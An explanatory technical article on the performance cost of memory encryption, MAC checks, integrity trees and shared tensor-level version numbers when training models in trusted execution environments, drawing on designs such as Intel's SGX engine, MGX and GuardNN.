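# The cost of fine-grained memory protection when training models in trusted execution environments

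## What does a trusted execution environment protect when a model is trained?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the standard definition of a TEE as an environment where outsiders cannot read or change the data, or change the code that processes it. Outsiders include other programs on the host, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the administrators, and anyone with physical access to the hardware. Most TEEs also let a customer verify remotely what is running before sending anything secret.

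Demand for trusted execution environments in machine learning comes mainly from people who train on rented machines. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry that a curious or compromised cloud provider with control of the hypervisor can copy the model's weights and the training data. The weights and the data may also belong to different parties. A hospital might want to fine-tune a vendor's model without showing the vendor its records, while the vendor does not want the hospital to copy the model. NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* lists federated learning as a further use, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data.

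### One training step

A server used for training might have one CPU and several GPUs, with each GPU holding a full copy of the model and working on its own share of the examples. GPUs and neural processing units (NPUs) are both accelerators, which are chips specialised for parallel arithmetic.

The training step begins on the CPU, which assembles a batch of training examples. The secret at this point is the training data, which is in the CPU's caches and in off-chip DRAM on the motherboard. Inside a TEE, the CPU encrypts data when writing it to DRAM and decrypts it when reading it back. In the system that Lee and colleagues studied, the CPU then encrypts the batch again, attaches a keyed checksum, and sends it to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices. The GPU decrypts the batch and verifies the checksum.

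The GPU then runs the forward pass, multiplying the batch through the weight matrices layer by layer and keeping the intermediate results for the backward pass. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights, intermediate results and gradients are all secret, and the gradients contain some information about the examples that produced them. Very little of this data fits on the chip, so nearly all of it moves in from off-chip memory and back out at every step. According to Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, an NVIDIA H100 has 50 MB of second-level cache and 80 GB of device memory.

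Each GPU processes different examples and so computes a different gradient. The GPUs must sum these gradients before updating any weights, using an all-reduce, one of several joint communication steps known as collectives. The gradients travel over a link between the GPUs, which is NVLink on NVIDIA machines. In the usual ring arrangement of N GPUs, each GPU cuts its gradient into N chunks. The chunks go round the ring once while each GPU adds its own contribution, and then the finished sums go round again so that every GPU has all of them. This takes 2(N−1) hops, and each GPU sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the whole gradient. If the link is untrusted, the sender has to encrypt the data at every hop and the receiver has to decrypt and verify it.

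In the last step, the optimizer uses the gradients to compute new weights. The popular Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. This optimizer state is as sensitive as the weights, since it records how the weights have been changing. In the simplest set-up it stays in GPU memory, but when it does not fit, the optimizer's work can move to the CPU. *TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bases its study on ZeRO-Offload, a training method that does this. The accelerator sends gradients to the CPU during the backward pass, and the CPU updates high-precision weights and optimizer state in its own memory, then sends 16-bit weights back. ZeRO-Offload made it possible to train a GPT-2 model with 10 billion parameters on a single V100 GPU. For a model of that size, with one 32-bit weight and two 32-bit averages per parameter, the CPU must read and rewrite about 120 GB at every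 step, all of it in memory that a TEE has to protect.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality means that an outsider who captures the data learns nothing from it. It fails if someone attaches a bus analyser, an ordinary tool for debugging hardware, to the PCIe slot and records batches and weights as they cross the bus. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

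Integrity means that the receiver can detect any change to the data. Encryption alone does not provide it. An attacker who flips bits in an encrypted gradient probably cannot choose the resulting value, but the receiver will still decrypt the gradient and use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn of such silent errors in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. They are particularly harmful in training, where noisy gradients make them harder to spot and the all-reduce spreads one corrupted value to every GPU.

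Freshness is the least obvious of these guarantees, and much of the cost of memory protection comes from it. It means that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose the optimizer writes new weights at step 1,000, and an attacker with access to the memory puts back the encrypted weights from step 999 together with their old checksum. Because both are genuine, the weights decrypt and the checksum matches, but the update is lost. An attacker who repeated this replay on one layer at every step could keep that layer frozen while the rest of the model trained, and the loss curve might look disappointing but not suspicious. To detect a replay, the processor needs a value that changes at every write, usually a version number, and must store it where the attacker cannot roll it back too.

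*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this threat in practice with a small circuit board that sits between a server and its memory module and drops chosen writes. The processor then reads stale data that still decrypts correctly. The paper compares encrypted memory without freshness protection to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

### Attestation

These protections help only a customer who can tell a real TEE from an imitation, which is the purpose of attestation. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's version, the customer opens a secure connection to the remote machine and sends a random challenge. The machine passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component, which gathers evidence about the state of the machine's software and data and signs it together with the challenge. The customer verifies the signature, compares the evidence with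 the values that the right software should produce, and checks that the reply contains the challenge, which rules out old evidence.

The data owner keeps the dataset encrypted in storage and hands over the key only when the attestation report passes. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the key cannot be included in the program because the program sits unencrypted on the host before it starts, so the host could read any secret in it. With GPUs there are two reports to verify, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The GPU's report depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

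Attestation mostly covers what the machine loaded at launch. It does not verify that the weights in memory three days later are the ones the optimizer wrote, which is the job of memory protection. Attestation also depends on memory protection, since De Meulemeester and colleagues used their dropped writes to forge an attestation report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys by tapping the memory bus, then passed off unprotected GPU workloads as protected ones. A valid report identifies software but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the connection, as SC Media describes in *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

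### Who the attacker is

Most research on memory protection uses the same threat model, in which only the chip is trusted. Han and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the operating system, can listen on the memory and PCIe buses, can alter or replay signals there, and can read what remains in memory chips after a shutdown (a cold boot attack). *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) and *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) still make nearly the same assumptions.

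Researchers disagree mainly about whether the accelerator's own memory needs protection. Han and colleagues assume GDDR, separate memory chips connected to the NPU by wires on a circuit board, where a probe can reach them. Many large GPUs instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the manufacturer stacks inside the same package as the processor. Wang and Oswald found that several GPU designs, including Graviton and Honeycomb, treat this memory as trusted for that reason and leave it unencrypted. Gu and colleagues also consider HBM probing out of scope for NVIDIA's GPUs, because an attacker would have to open the package and would probably destroy the chip. If the accelerator's memory is considered safe, it needs no version numbers or checksums, and most of the overhead shifts to protecting the CPU's memory and the links.

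Sources also disagree on whether CPU protections cover physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers bus monitoring and cold boot attacks in scope, but ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their guarantees.

Some things almost everyone excludes:

- **Timing, power and electromagnetic leaks.** An attacker may infer secrets from how long an operation takes or how much current it draws, without ever touching the encrypted data.
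- **Access patterns.** Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes Membuster, an attack that recovered the English words a user looked up in a protected dictionary program just by watching the bus. In a dense network the order of reads depends on the shapes of the layers, so it gives away the architecture rather than the data. An embedding table is closer to the dictionary: the row that the processor fetches identifies the token.
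- **Denial of service.** Whoever controls the host can always cut the power. A TEE can keep the operator from reading a training run, but not from ending it.
- **Attacks through the training data itself.** If the data owner supplies poisoned examples, the TEE will faithfully train on them.

The threat model also excludes the manufacturer. Anyone who has the keys in the hardware, or can force the manufacturer to hand them over, can defeat all the protections described above.

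### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted numbers and never holds the key. In multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and they compute the result together by exchanging messages.

Training under homomorphic encryption is slow. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) cites a measurement by Rho and colleagues, who fine-tuned a two-layer BERT-style model this way on eight RTX 4090 GPUs. One pass over CoLA, a small language dataset, took 67.1 hours. Scaling that result to Qwen3-1.7B, which is still a small model, gives an optimistic estimate of about 2,820 seconds per training example. At that rate, the eight GPUs would need about 89 years for one pass over a million examples.

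The field is improving quickly. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-layer BERT-style model with a batch size of 16 in 650 seconds, eight times faster than the best earlier work. But another eightfold speedup would only reduce the 89 years to 11. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes training deep networks under homomorphic encryption as largely unexplored and as requiring much more computation and memory than inference.

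Wang and Oswald report that the performance of multi-party computation depends heavily on the number of parties and the operations involved, and that communication becomes the main bottleneck when the parties are in different places. Unlike a TEE, homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that the server ran the right computation. The security of both cryptographic methods can be analysed mathematically, whereas a TEE's customer has to trust a chip maker. So far, TEEs have been preferred for large training runs because they are faster.

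### Lines, tiles and tensors

The designers of a TEE that protects off-chip memory must choose how much data each version number and each checksum covers. This amount is the protection granularity.

A processor moves data to and from memory in cache lines, usually of 64 bytes. A training program works on tensors, which are arrays such as a weight matrix or its gradient. An accelerator loads a tensor one piece, or tile, at a time. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 32 MiB, which is 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers (32 KiB each) or 524,288 cache lines. The matrix may therefore need one version number, 1,024 or 524,288, depending on whether each tensor, tile or cache line has its own.

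CPU designs keep a version number for every cache line because an ordinary program may read or write any line at any moment. Training rarely accesses memory so unpredictably. Han and colleagues examined the tensors that the optimizer processes in a range of models. They found only a few hundred, many of them megabytes in size, and the CPU reads and updates each one element by element in a regular order.

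## How is memory encrypted and checked, and why are 64-byte blocks expensive?

Intel has the best-documented design for protecting memory one cache line at a time. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the unit that Intel built into its Skylake processors for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE. The unit extends the memory controller and handles every line that passes between the chip and a reserved region of DRAM, 128 MB by default. Much of the research on accelerators uses this engine as the baseline to improve on.

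### Encryption with a version number

The engine relies on AES, the standard cipher, which turns 16 bytes into 16 random-looking bytes under a secret key. The obvious way to use AES would be to run the data through it. Intel's engine runs the line's address and version number through it instead. The output is called a one-time pad, and the engine combines it with the data by XOR, which flips a data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

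ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES(key, address, version number)

XORing with the same pad again restores the original bits, so decryption is the same operation as encryption. Cryptographers call this counter mode because the version number counts the writes to the line. A 64-byte line needs four 16-byte pads, so the engine also feeds in a two-bit position number to make the pads differ.

Processors encrypt memory this way because it is faster. In *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees* (2007), Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues simulated a processor that needs 200 cycles to fetch a line from memory and 80 cycles for AES. If the data itself went through the cipher, every read would take 280 cycles. In counter mode the processor can make the pad while the data is still on its way, so the read takes 200 cycles and one XOR. This works only if the version number is already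 on the chip. If it has to come from memory too, the pad is ready after about 280 cycles and counter mode is no faster.

Secrecy depends on never using the same pad twice. Suppose the processor encrypts plaintexts P1 and P2 with the same pad. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the pad:

C1 XOR C2 = P1 XOR P2

An attacker who has recorded both ciphertexts and can guess one plaintext can compute the other. For example, if the pad is 10110010, P1 is 00000000 and P2 is 01100001, the ciphertexts are 10110010 and 11010011. Their XOR is 01100001, which is P2 because P1 is all zeros. Even without a guess, the attacker could XOR a weight's ciphertexts from steps 999 and 1,000 to see exactly which bits the optimizer changed.

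Neural networks make plaintext easy to guess because many of their values are zero. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* describes an attack on designs that save AES hardware by using one pad for all the 16-byte pieces of a larger block. The most frequent ciphertext piece in the block is probably an encrypted zero, which is the pad itself. The attacker can then use the pad to decrypt the rest of the block.

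Version numbers can be public. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022), which describes a memory protection scheme for accelerators, points out that the method's security depends on the integrity of the version numbers, not their secrecy. If an attacker rolled a line's version number back from 1,000 to 999, the processor would use 1,000 again at the next write and encrypt different data with the same pad. Replaying a version number therefore threatens the secrecy of the data as well as its freshness.

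Encryption alone adds chip area but no memory traffic, apart from the version numbers. The fastest AES unit listed in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* processes 16 bytes per cycle and uses 78,800 logic gates. An accelerator that moves 2 TB/s at a clock speed of 1.5 GHz would need about 84 of these units, or 6.6 million gates. That is a lot for a small edge chip but probably little for a data-centre GPU with tens of billions of transistors.

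### Checking with a MAC

In counter mode, an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. To detect such changes, the processor computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum, at every write:

MAC = hash(key, ciphertext, address, version number)

The memory encryption engine stores a message authentication code (MAC) in memory, recomputes it at every read and compares the two. The MAC key is separate from the encryption key. In Intel's engine the MAC has 56 bits, so a blind forgery succeeds on average once in 2^56 attempts. After a failed attempt, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine hangs until someone reboots it, which also changes the keys. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years, even if each attempt and reboot took only one millisecond. This policy also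 means that a single detected change stops a training run, which must then restart from its last checkpoint.

The inputs to the hash determine which attacks it detects. An attacker who writes new ciphertext cannot produce a matching MAC without the key. Each MAC is also computed from the line's address, so the check fails if an attacker swaps two valid lines, such as two pieces of the same weight matrix.

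A replay of step 999 still passes the check if the attacker restores the line's old version number along with its old ciphertext and MAC, because the three old values are consistent with one another. Some of the data used for the check therefore has to stay on the chip.

### The integrity tree

Storing every version number on the chip would take far too much space. With an integrity tree, the processor can check all of them using a few kilobytes of on-chip storage.

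Intel's engine packs eight version numbers into one 64-byte line, and a MAC fills the rest of the line. The engine computes this MAC over the eight version numbers and a counter from the next level up, which it increments whenever one of the eight changes. Eight of these counters share a line with another MAC, which depends on a counter one level higher, and so on. The top level takes up 4 KB and stays on the chip.

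In the earlier replay example, the data's MAC still matches the old version number. The engine then checks the line that holds the version number. That line's MAC no longer matches, because the counter above it has advanced since step 999. The attacker can also restore the old counter, but then the mismatch appears one level higher. To avoid a mismatch at the top level, the attacker would have to change a value inside the chip.

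A complete write goes as follows:

1. The engine fetches the line's version number and the counters above it, and verifies them up to a value that it already trusts.
2. It increments the version number and each counter on the path to the root.
3. It makes four pads from the address and the new version number, and XORs them with the data.
4. It computes the MAC of the new ciphertext.
5. It recomputes the MAC of every version or counter line that it changed, and sends everything to memory.

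The design is insecure without the first step, even when the processor is about to overwrite the data. One MAC covers eight version numbers, so a write to one data line also re-certifies the version numbers of seven neighbours. Without this step, if an attacker had just put back an old number for one of those neighbours, the engine would sign it as valid.

For a read:

1. The engine requests the data, the MAC and the version number. It works out the addresses of the last two from the address of the data.
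2. It verifies the version number through the tree.
3. It makes the pads, if possible while the data is still on its way.
4. It recomputes the MAC from the ciphertext and compares it with the stored one.
5. If everything matches, it XORs the ciphertext with the pads and hands the data to the processor's cache.

When its cache is empty, Intel's memory encryption engine fetches six lines from memory to deliver one: the data, the MAC, the version number and one from each of three levels of the integrity tree.

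### Why the tree can leave out the data

Earlier trees covered all the data in memory. Rogers and colleagues showed that a tree over the version numbers alone gives the same protection, and called it a Bonsai Merkle tree because it is much smaller.

If the tree protects the version numbers and every MAC covers the version number and the address, an attacker can change only the ciphertext and its MAC. Forging a valid new pair requires the key. Restoring an old pair fails because the processor checks the old MAC with the current version number, and the tree prevents the attacker from restoring the old version number.

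Rogers and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on 21 ordinary CPU programs. Encryption and checking together slowed the programs by an average of 12.1% with a tree over the data and 1.8% with the smaller tree. Most of the gain came from freeing space in the second-level cache, where the share taken up by tree nodes fell from 32% to 2%. The simulated processor did not wait for a check to finish before continuing, so both slowdowns are smaller than they would be if it had waited.

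Those figures also depend on very small version numbers. Rogers and colleagues gave each line a 7-bit counter and let all 64 lines of a 4 KiB page share one 64-bit identifier, for a total of 64 bytes per page, or 1.6%. When a counter overflows, the processor gives the page a new identifier and re-encrypts the whole page. Intel avoids this with 56-bit version numbers, which Gueron calculates would take about eight years of continuous writing to use up. But these version numbers take up as much memory as the MACs, so a tree over them is no smaller than a tree over the MACs. Gueron notes that either would be secure. An accelerator that copies Intel's design therefore uses the same logic as the Bonsai tree but loses most of its savings.

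### The arithmetic for 40 GiB

Suppose an accelerator protects 40 GiB of data in this way, divided into about 671 million lines of 64 bytes. A 56-bit version number adds 7 bytes to each line, or 10.9%, so the version numbers take about 4.4 GiB and the MACs another 4.4 GiB. In practice, the version numbers and the MACs take 5 GiB each, or 12.5%, because Intel's layout puts only eight version numbers or eight MACs in a 64-byte line. Every level of the tree is an eighth the size of the one below it.

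| Item | Size | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 5 GiB | 12.5% |
| Version numbers | 5 GiB | 12.5% |
| Tree, level 1 | 640 MiB | 1.6% |
| Tree, level 2 | 80 MiB | 0.2% |
| Tree, level 3 | 10 MiB | 0.02% |
| Tree, levels 4 to 6 | 1.4 MiB | under 0.01% |
| Root, on the chip | 2.5 KiB | |

The total outside the chip is about 10.7 GiB, or 26.8% of the data. If the accelerator has only 40 GiB of memory in all, about 31.5 GiB is left for the model. The tree takes up little of the storage, but it is deeper than in SGX, and a read with nothing cached touches nine lines instead of six.

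Larger blocks reduce these numbers proportionally. One 64-bit MAC for every 512 bytes takes 640 MiB, or 1.6% of the data. MGX does this for most data and computes version numbers on the chip, so it needs neither stored version numbers nor the tree.

### Why caches do not help with tensors

The metadata takes up a tolerable amount of storage, but it also shares the memory bus with the data, which is a bigger problem. Transferring each line of metadata takes time that could have been spent transferring a line of weights.

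On a CPU, a small cache avoids much of this traffic. Intel's engine keeps recently used version numbers and tree counters on the chip, and when it finds the version number there, it needs only two lines from memory, the data and the MAC. Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14% for a Go-playing program on ten inputs, with an average of 5.5%. The slowdown was larger on inputs that caused more misses in the processor's cache.

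A metadata cache helps when neighbouring data lines share a line of metadata and when the same data is read again soon, but a streamed tensor benefits only from the sharing. When an accelerator reads a weight matrix from start to finish, one line of MACs and one line of version numbers serve eight neighbouring data lines. Neither is needed again until the accelerator returns to the same part of the matrix, perhaps in the backward pass, and by then other metadata has replaced them. A 32 MiB matrix has 8 MiB of metadata, half of it version numbers and half MACs. The cache that Hua and colleagues simulated holds 32 KB, 1/256 of that total. They report that a larger cache does not help unless it is big enough to keep metadata from one layer to the next. For 1 GiB of weights, that would take more than 256 MiB, about five times the size of the H100's second-level cache.

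For every eight data lines it streams in, the accelerator also reads one line of MACs, one line of version numbers and a small share of the tree, which adds 26.8% to the traffic. Writing can add twice as much, approaching 54%, because the accelerator has to load the metadata lines onto the chip, update them and write them back. Training writes intermediate results, gradients and new weights at every step. Large matrix multiplications add more traffic when the accelerator splits them into rounds. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* points out that the accelerator then stores and reloads partial sums in every round and needs new MACs for them each time.

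Some CPU programs have the same problem. In *Compact Leakage-Free Support for Integrity and Reliability*, Taassori, Balasubramonian and colleagues studied memory-intensive programs and found that processors rarely reuse a MAC before it leaves the cache. When data was missing from the cache, the MAC and version number were missing too about 30% of the time. They attribute most of the slowdown to the extra bandwidth rather than the delay of each check, because a processor can hide delay by working ahead, but that doesn't help when the memory bus is full.

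### What simulations of the 64-byte baseline found

MGX has the most useful measurement for training. Hua and colleagues simulated Intel's scheme on two accelerators, with 16 GB of protected memory and an eight-way tree. Each 64-byte block had a 56-bit version number and a 56-bit MAC. The larger accelerator resembles Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU v1), with 65,536 arithmetic units, 24 MB of on-chip memory and four channels of DDR4 memory. The smaller one resembles a Samsung phone chip. The training workloads were four image classifiers and the language model BERT.

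Memory traffic in training rose by 37.8% on the larger chip and 42.9% on the smaller one, an average of 40.4%. Training took 1.32 times as long, so the chip completed about 24% fewer steps per hour. The increases were smaller for inference, which had 36% more traffic and took 1.24 times as long.

Hua and colleagues also measured the two sources of overhead separately. Training took 1.12 times as long as with no protection when they kept a MAC for every 64 bytes but removed the stored version numbers and their tree. It took 1.20 times as long when they kept the stored version numbers and tree but used coarse MACs. The two overheads add up to the total, so MACs cause a little over a third of the slowdown and version numbers with their tree cause the rest. Version numbers take up the same space as MACs but slow training more because only they need a tree.

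Two later simulations give similar results for inference. In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 13 networks on another simulated TPU v1 and found 30% more traffic and a 22% slowdown. With MACs alone, traffic rose by 12.5% and the slowdown was 11%. In *Unified Memory Protection with Multi-granular MAC and Integrity Tree for Heterogeneous Processors*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) simulated an edge chip whose CPU, GPU and NPUs share one memory. The NPU's traffic rose by 26.9%, almost exactly the increase expected from the layout for streamed reads.

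| Simulation at 64 bytes | Extra traffic | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, training | 40.4% | 32% |
| Hua and colleagues, inference | 36.1% | 24% |
| Xuan and colleagues, inference, server chip | 30% | 22% |
| Lee and colleagues, edge chip, NPU | 26.9% | 21.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, edge chip, GPU | 27.1% | 9.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, edge chip, CPU | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Hua and colleagues, genome alignment | 34% | 14% |

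The GPU and the NPU on the edge chip have nearly the same extra traffic, but the GPU loses less than half as much time as the NPU. The genome accelerator shows a similar gap, which Hua and colleagues attribute to the accelerator being limited more by arithmetic than by memory.

### From traffic to lost throughput

An accelerator normally fetches the next tile while it computes on the current one, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

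step time = max(compute time, memory time × (1 + metadata share))

The metadata share is the extra traffic divided by the ordinary traffic, which was 0.40 in Hua and colleagues' training runs. The formula gives a best case because it assumes perfect overlap and ignores the delay of individual checks. Two examples show how much the results can vary. Both use a hypothetical accelerator that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and moves 2 TB of data per second.

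In the compute-bound example, the accelerator multiplies a batch of 8,192 tokens by a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix. This takes about 275 billion operations, or 0.92 ms. The weights, inputs and outputs total 168 MB, and moving each across the memory bus once takes 0.084 ms. Metadata raises the memory time to 0.118 ms, which is still far below 0.92 ms, so the step time does not change. Metadata would have to increase memory traffic elevenfold before the step took longer.

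The optimizer is memory-bound. For each parameter, Adam reads a 32-bit weight, two 32-bit averages and a 16-bit gradient. It writes back the weight and the averages, along with a 16-bit copy of the weight for the next forward pass. That is 28 bytes per parameter, so updating a model with 2 billion parameters moves 56 GB, which takes 28 ms. The arithmetic is only a few operations per parameter and takes perhaps 2 ms. With metadata, the update takes 39 ms, which reduces its throughput by 29%.

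A training step contains both compute-bound and memory-bound work, so the formula must be applied to each phase separately. The forward and backward passes need about six operations per parameter per token, or 328 ms for the same model and batch. If all of that were compute-bound, protection would lengthen the whole step from 356 ms to 367 ms, or 3%. But normalisation layers and activation functions also stream large tensors and do little arithmetic on them. If they add another 60 ms, the slowdown rises to about 8%. A larger batch makes the optimizer's share of the step smaller, because the weights change only once per step, but it doesn't shrink the share of the normalisation layers, whose tensors grow with the batch.

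These figures are well below the 32% that Hua and colleagues found, largely because the hardware differs. Their larger chip performs about 1,200 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, against 150 for the imaginary accelerator, so memory limits it much sooner. Its ordinary DDR4 channels provide roughly 77 GB/s, and TPU v1 itself was an inference chip. The 32% figure is probably too high for large matrix multiplications on a current training accelerator.

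Hua and colleagues also did not model the weight update, because their simulator had no such operation. Including it would raise the number, since the update is the most memory-bound part of the step and nearly half of its traffic is writes, which need the most metadata.

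## Can a whole tensor share one version number?

An accelerator does not need to store version numbers if it can compute each one when needed. A CPU cannot easily do this because its cache evicts lines whenever it needs space, so neighbouring lines may have been written back to memory a different number of times. Neural network accelerators mostly use on-chip memory that software controls directly. Before the run starts, a compiler plans when each tile moves on and off the chip. A layer normally writes every part of its output the same number of times, so one version number can describe the whole output.

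MGX, designed by Hua and colleagues, relies on this regularity. A small control processor on the accelerator chip runs the kernel, the compiled program that issues the accelerator's commands. The kernel supplies a version number with every read and write. A write needs a number higher than any used before at that address, and a read needs the number from the latest write there. The version numbers never leave the chip, so an attacker cannot roll them back and the accelerator needs no integrity tree. The MACs are the only security metadata it still stores in memory.

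### A tiled matrix multiplication

Hua and colleagues illustrate the method by multiplying matrix A by matrix B to get C. The kernel cuts A into two tiles, B into four and C into two:

C1 = A1·B1 + A2·B3

C2 = A1·B2 + A2·B4

Suppose A, B and C all start with version number n. The accelerator uses A1 for both halves of C before it loads A2, so it has to write partial results to memory and read them back later.

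| Step | Computation | Read from C | Write to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1·B1 | nothing | C1 at n+1 |
| 2 | A1·B2 | nothing | C2 at n+1 |
| 3 | C1 + A2·B3 | C1 at n+1 | C1 at n+2 |
| 4 | C2 + A2·B4 | C2 at n+1 | C2 at n+2 |

Every read of A and B uses version number n, because nothing writes to them. After step 3, C1 is at n+2 while C2 is still at n+1, so the kernel must either keep a number for each tile or work out each tile's number from the kernel's position in the loop. After step 4, the two tiles match again and C needs only one number.

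A 32 KiB tile covers 512 cache lines. Each time the accelerator wrote a tile of that size, Intel's engine would have to update 512 stored version numbers and the tree above them, whereas MGX would update one number on the chip.

### Why sharing is safe

Giving 512 lines the same version number doesn't cause the pad reuse that breaks counter mode, because the pad also depends on the address. C1 and C2 are at different addresses, so their pads differ even though both use n+1. The same is true of every 16-byte piece within a tile. A pad repeats only if the address and the version number both repeat. Sharing is therefore safe as long as the accelerator writes each address at most once under any given version number. It can write the addresses in any order and read them any number of times.

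If a faulty kernel wrote the final C1 at n+1 instead of n+2, the partial and final results would be encrypted with the same pad, which would leak information about both. Freshness would also fail, because both versions of C1 would have a valid MAC for n+1, and the attacker could replace the final result with the partial one undetected.

With a correct kernel, this replay fails. The attacker restores the partial C1 and its old MAC, but the kernel reads C1 with version number n+2. The accelerator recomputes the MAC with n+2, and the result doesn't match the old MAC, which it computed with n+1. Integrity trees exist to protect this version number, but here the number comes from inside the chip, so it doesn't need a tree.

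### A full training iteration

For training, MGX keeps separate version numbers for features (the layers' outputs), weights and gradients. Two bits of each number indicate which of the three it is for, so a feature and a gradient can never have the same number, even if one later overwrites the other in memory.

Suppose layer 2 of a three-layer network works in tiles and writes its output twice. Suppose also that the version numbers for features have reached 100, those for gradients 200, and the one for weights 50.

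1. Layer 1 reads the batch at 100 and its weights at 50, and writes its output at 101.
2. Layer 2 reads that output at 101. It writes partial results at 102 and final results at 103.
3. Layer 3 reads the final results at 103 and writes its own output at 104. All these outputs stay in memory for the backward pass.
4. The accelerator compares the output with the right answer and writes the first gradient at 201.
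5. Layer 3 reads this gradient, its weights at 50 and its saved input at 103. It writes a gradient for layer 2 at 202 and its new weights at 51.
6. Layer 2 reads the gradient at 202, its weights at 50 and its saved input at 101. It writes a gradient for layer 1 at 203 and its new weights at 51.
7. Layer 1 reads the gradient at 203 and the original batch at 100, and writes its new weights at 51.

The backward pass only reads the saved features, so their version numbers stay the same. The weights of the whole network need only one version number because each weight changes exactly once per iteration. Partway through the backward pass, some layers are at version 51 and others are still at 50, but the kernel tracks which layers it has finished.

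Shared version numbers take little storage. Hua and colleagues calculate that a 127-layer network needs 1 KB for inference, with one 8-byte number for each layer's features and one for all the weights. Training would roughly double that because it also needs version numbers for the gradients. An accelerator running a 1,000-layer network on 1,000 inputs per second would take about 280,000 years to run out of version numbers, after which it would have to re-encrypt its memory with a new key.

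MGX's example uses plain gradient descent, which applies each weight's gradient as soon as the accelerator computes it. MGX does not discuss Adam, but the same method should work. Adam's two running averages have their own addresses and also change exactly once per step, so they could share the weights' version number. Large training runs often add up gradients over several small batches before updating the weights, and those sums would need a separate version number that increases with every batch.

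### How much time MGX saves

In Hua and colleagues' simulations, MGX reduced the average training overhead from 32% to 4.7%. Extra memory traffic fell from 37.8% to 2.7% on the larger chip and from 42.9% to 3.5% on the smaller one.

Sharing version numbers reduces overhead more than MGX's other change, larger MAC blocks. Sharing alone left an overhead of about 12%, compared with about 20% for larger MAC blocks alone. That 12% cannot get lower while every 64-byte line has its own MAC.

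Neither the 32% nor the 4.7% includes the weight update. Sharing a version number should work well there, since the optimizer goes through whole tensors in order. In the earlier example with 2 billion parameters, 3.5% extra traffic would lengthen the update from 28 ms to about 29 ms, instead of 39 ms.

### Where the number is kept, and who must be trusted

The customer of an MGX accelerator must trust the kernel, which the accelerator attests and runs from on-chip memory, and a TEE on the host CPU, which prepares the training data and sends it to the accelerator. If the accelerator relies on the CPU to choose its operations, the scheduling software in that TEE also helps determine the version numbers.

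*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier design from the same group, does not require trusting the host. It puts three counters on the accelerator to track the number of inputs so far, feature writes for the current input, and weight updates. The accelerator encrypts new features under a combination of the first two counters. Gradients reuse the version numbers of the matching features, which is safe because gradients and features are stored at different addresses.

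For reads, GuardNN takes the version number from the untrusted host. The number only affects decryption, so if the host supplies the wrong one, the accelerator decrypts the data to nonsense. The host cannot see the result, because no instruction outputs unencrypted data.

Integrity is harder to guarantee when the host is untrusted. A malicious host could supply an old version number while an accomplice restores the matching old data and MAC, and the check would pass. GuardNN therefore hashes every instruction and its arguments, including the version numbers used for reads, and signs the hash along with the output. A customer who knows the right instruction sequence can detect the attack, but only after the computation has finished. For a training run that takes weeks, the customer would probably want signatures at intermediate points.

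GuardNN also exists as a working prototype on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. With encryption but no integrity checks, it slowed inference on four image classifiers by 0.2% to 3.1%. In a simulation with integrity checks, training took about 7% longer than without protection, against 29% for Intel's scheme. (The paper's text prints 1.07%, but this is evidently a ratio of 1.07, since a table gives a similar inference result as 1.05 times.)

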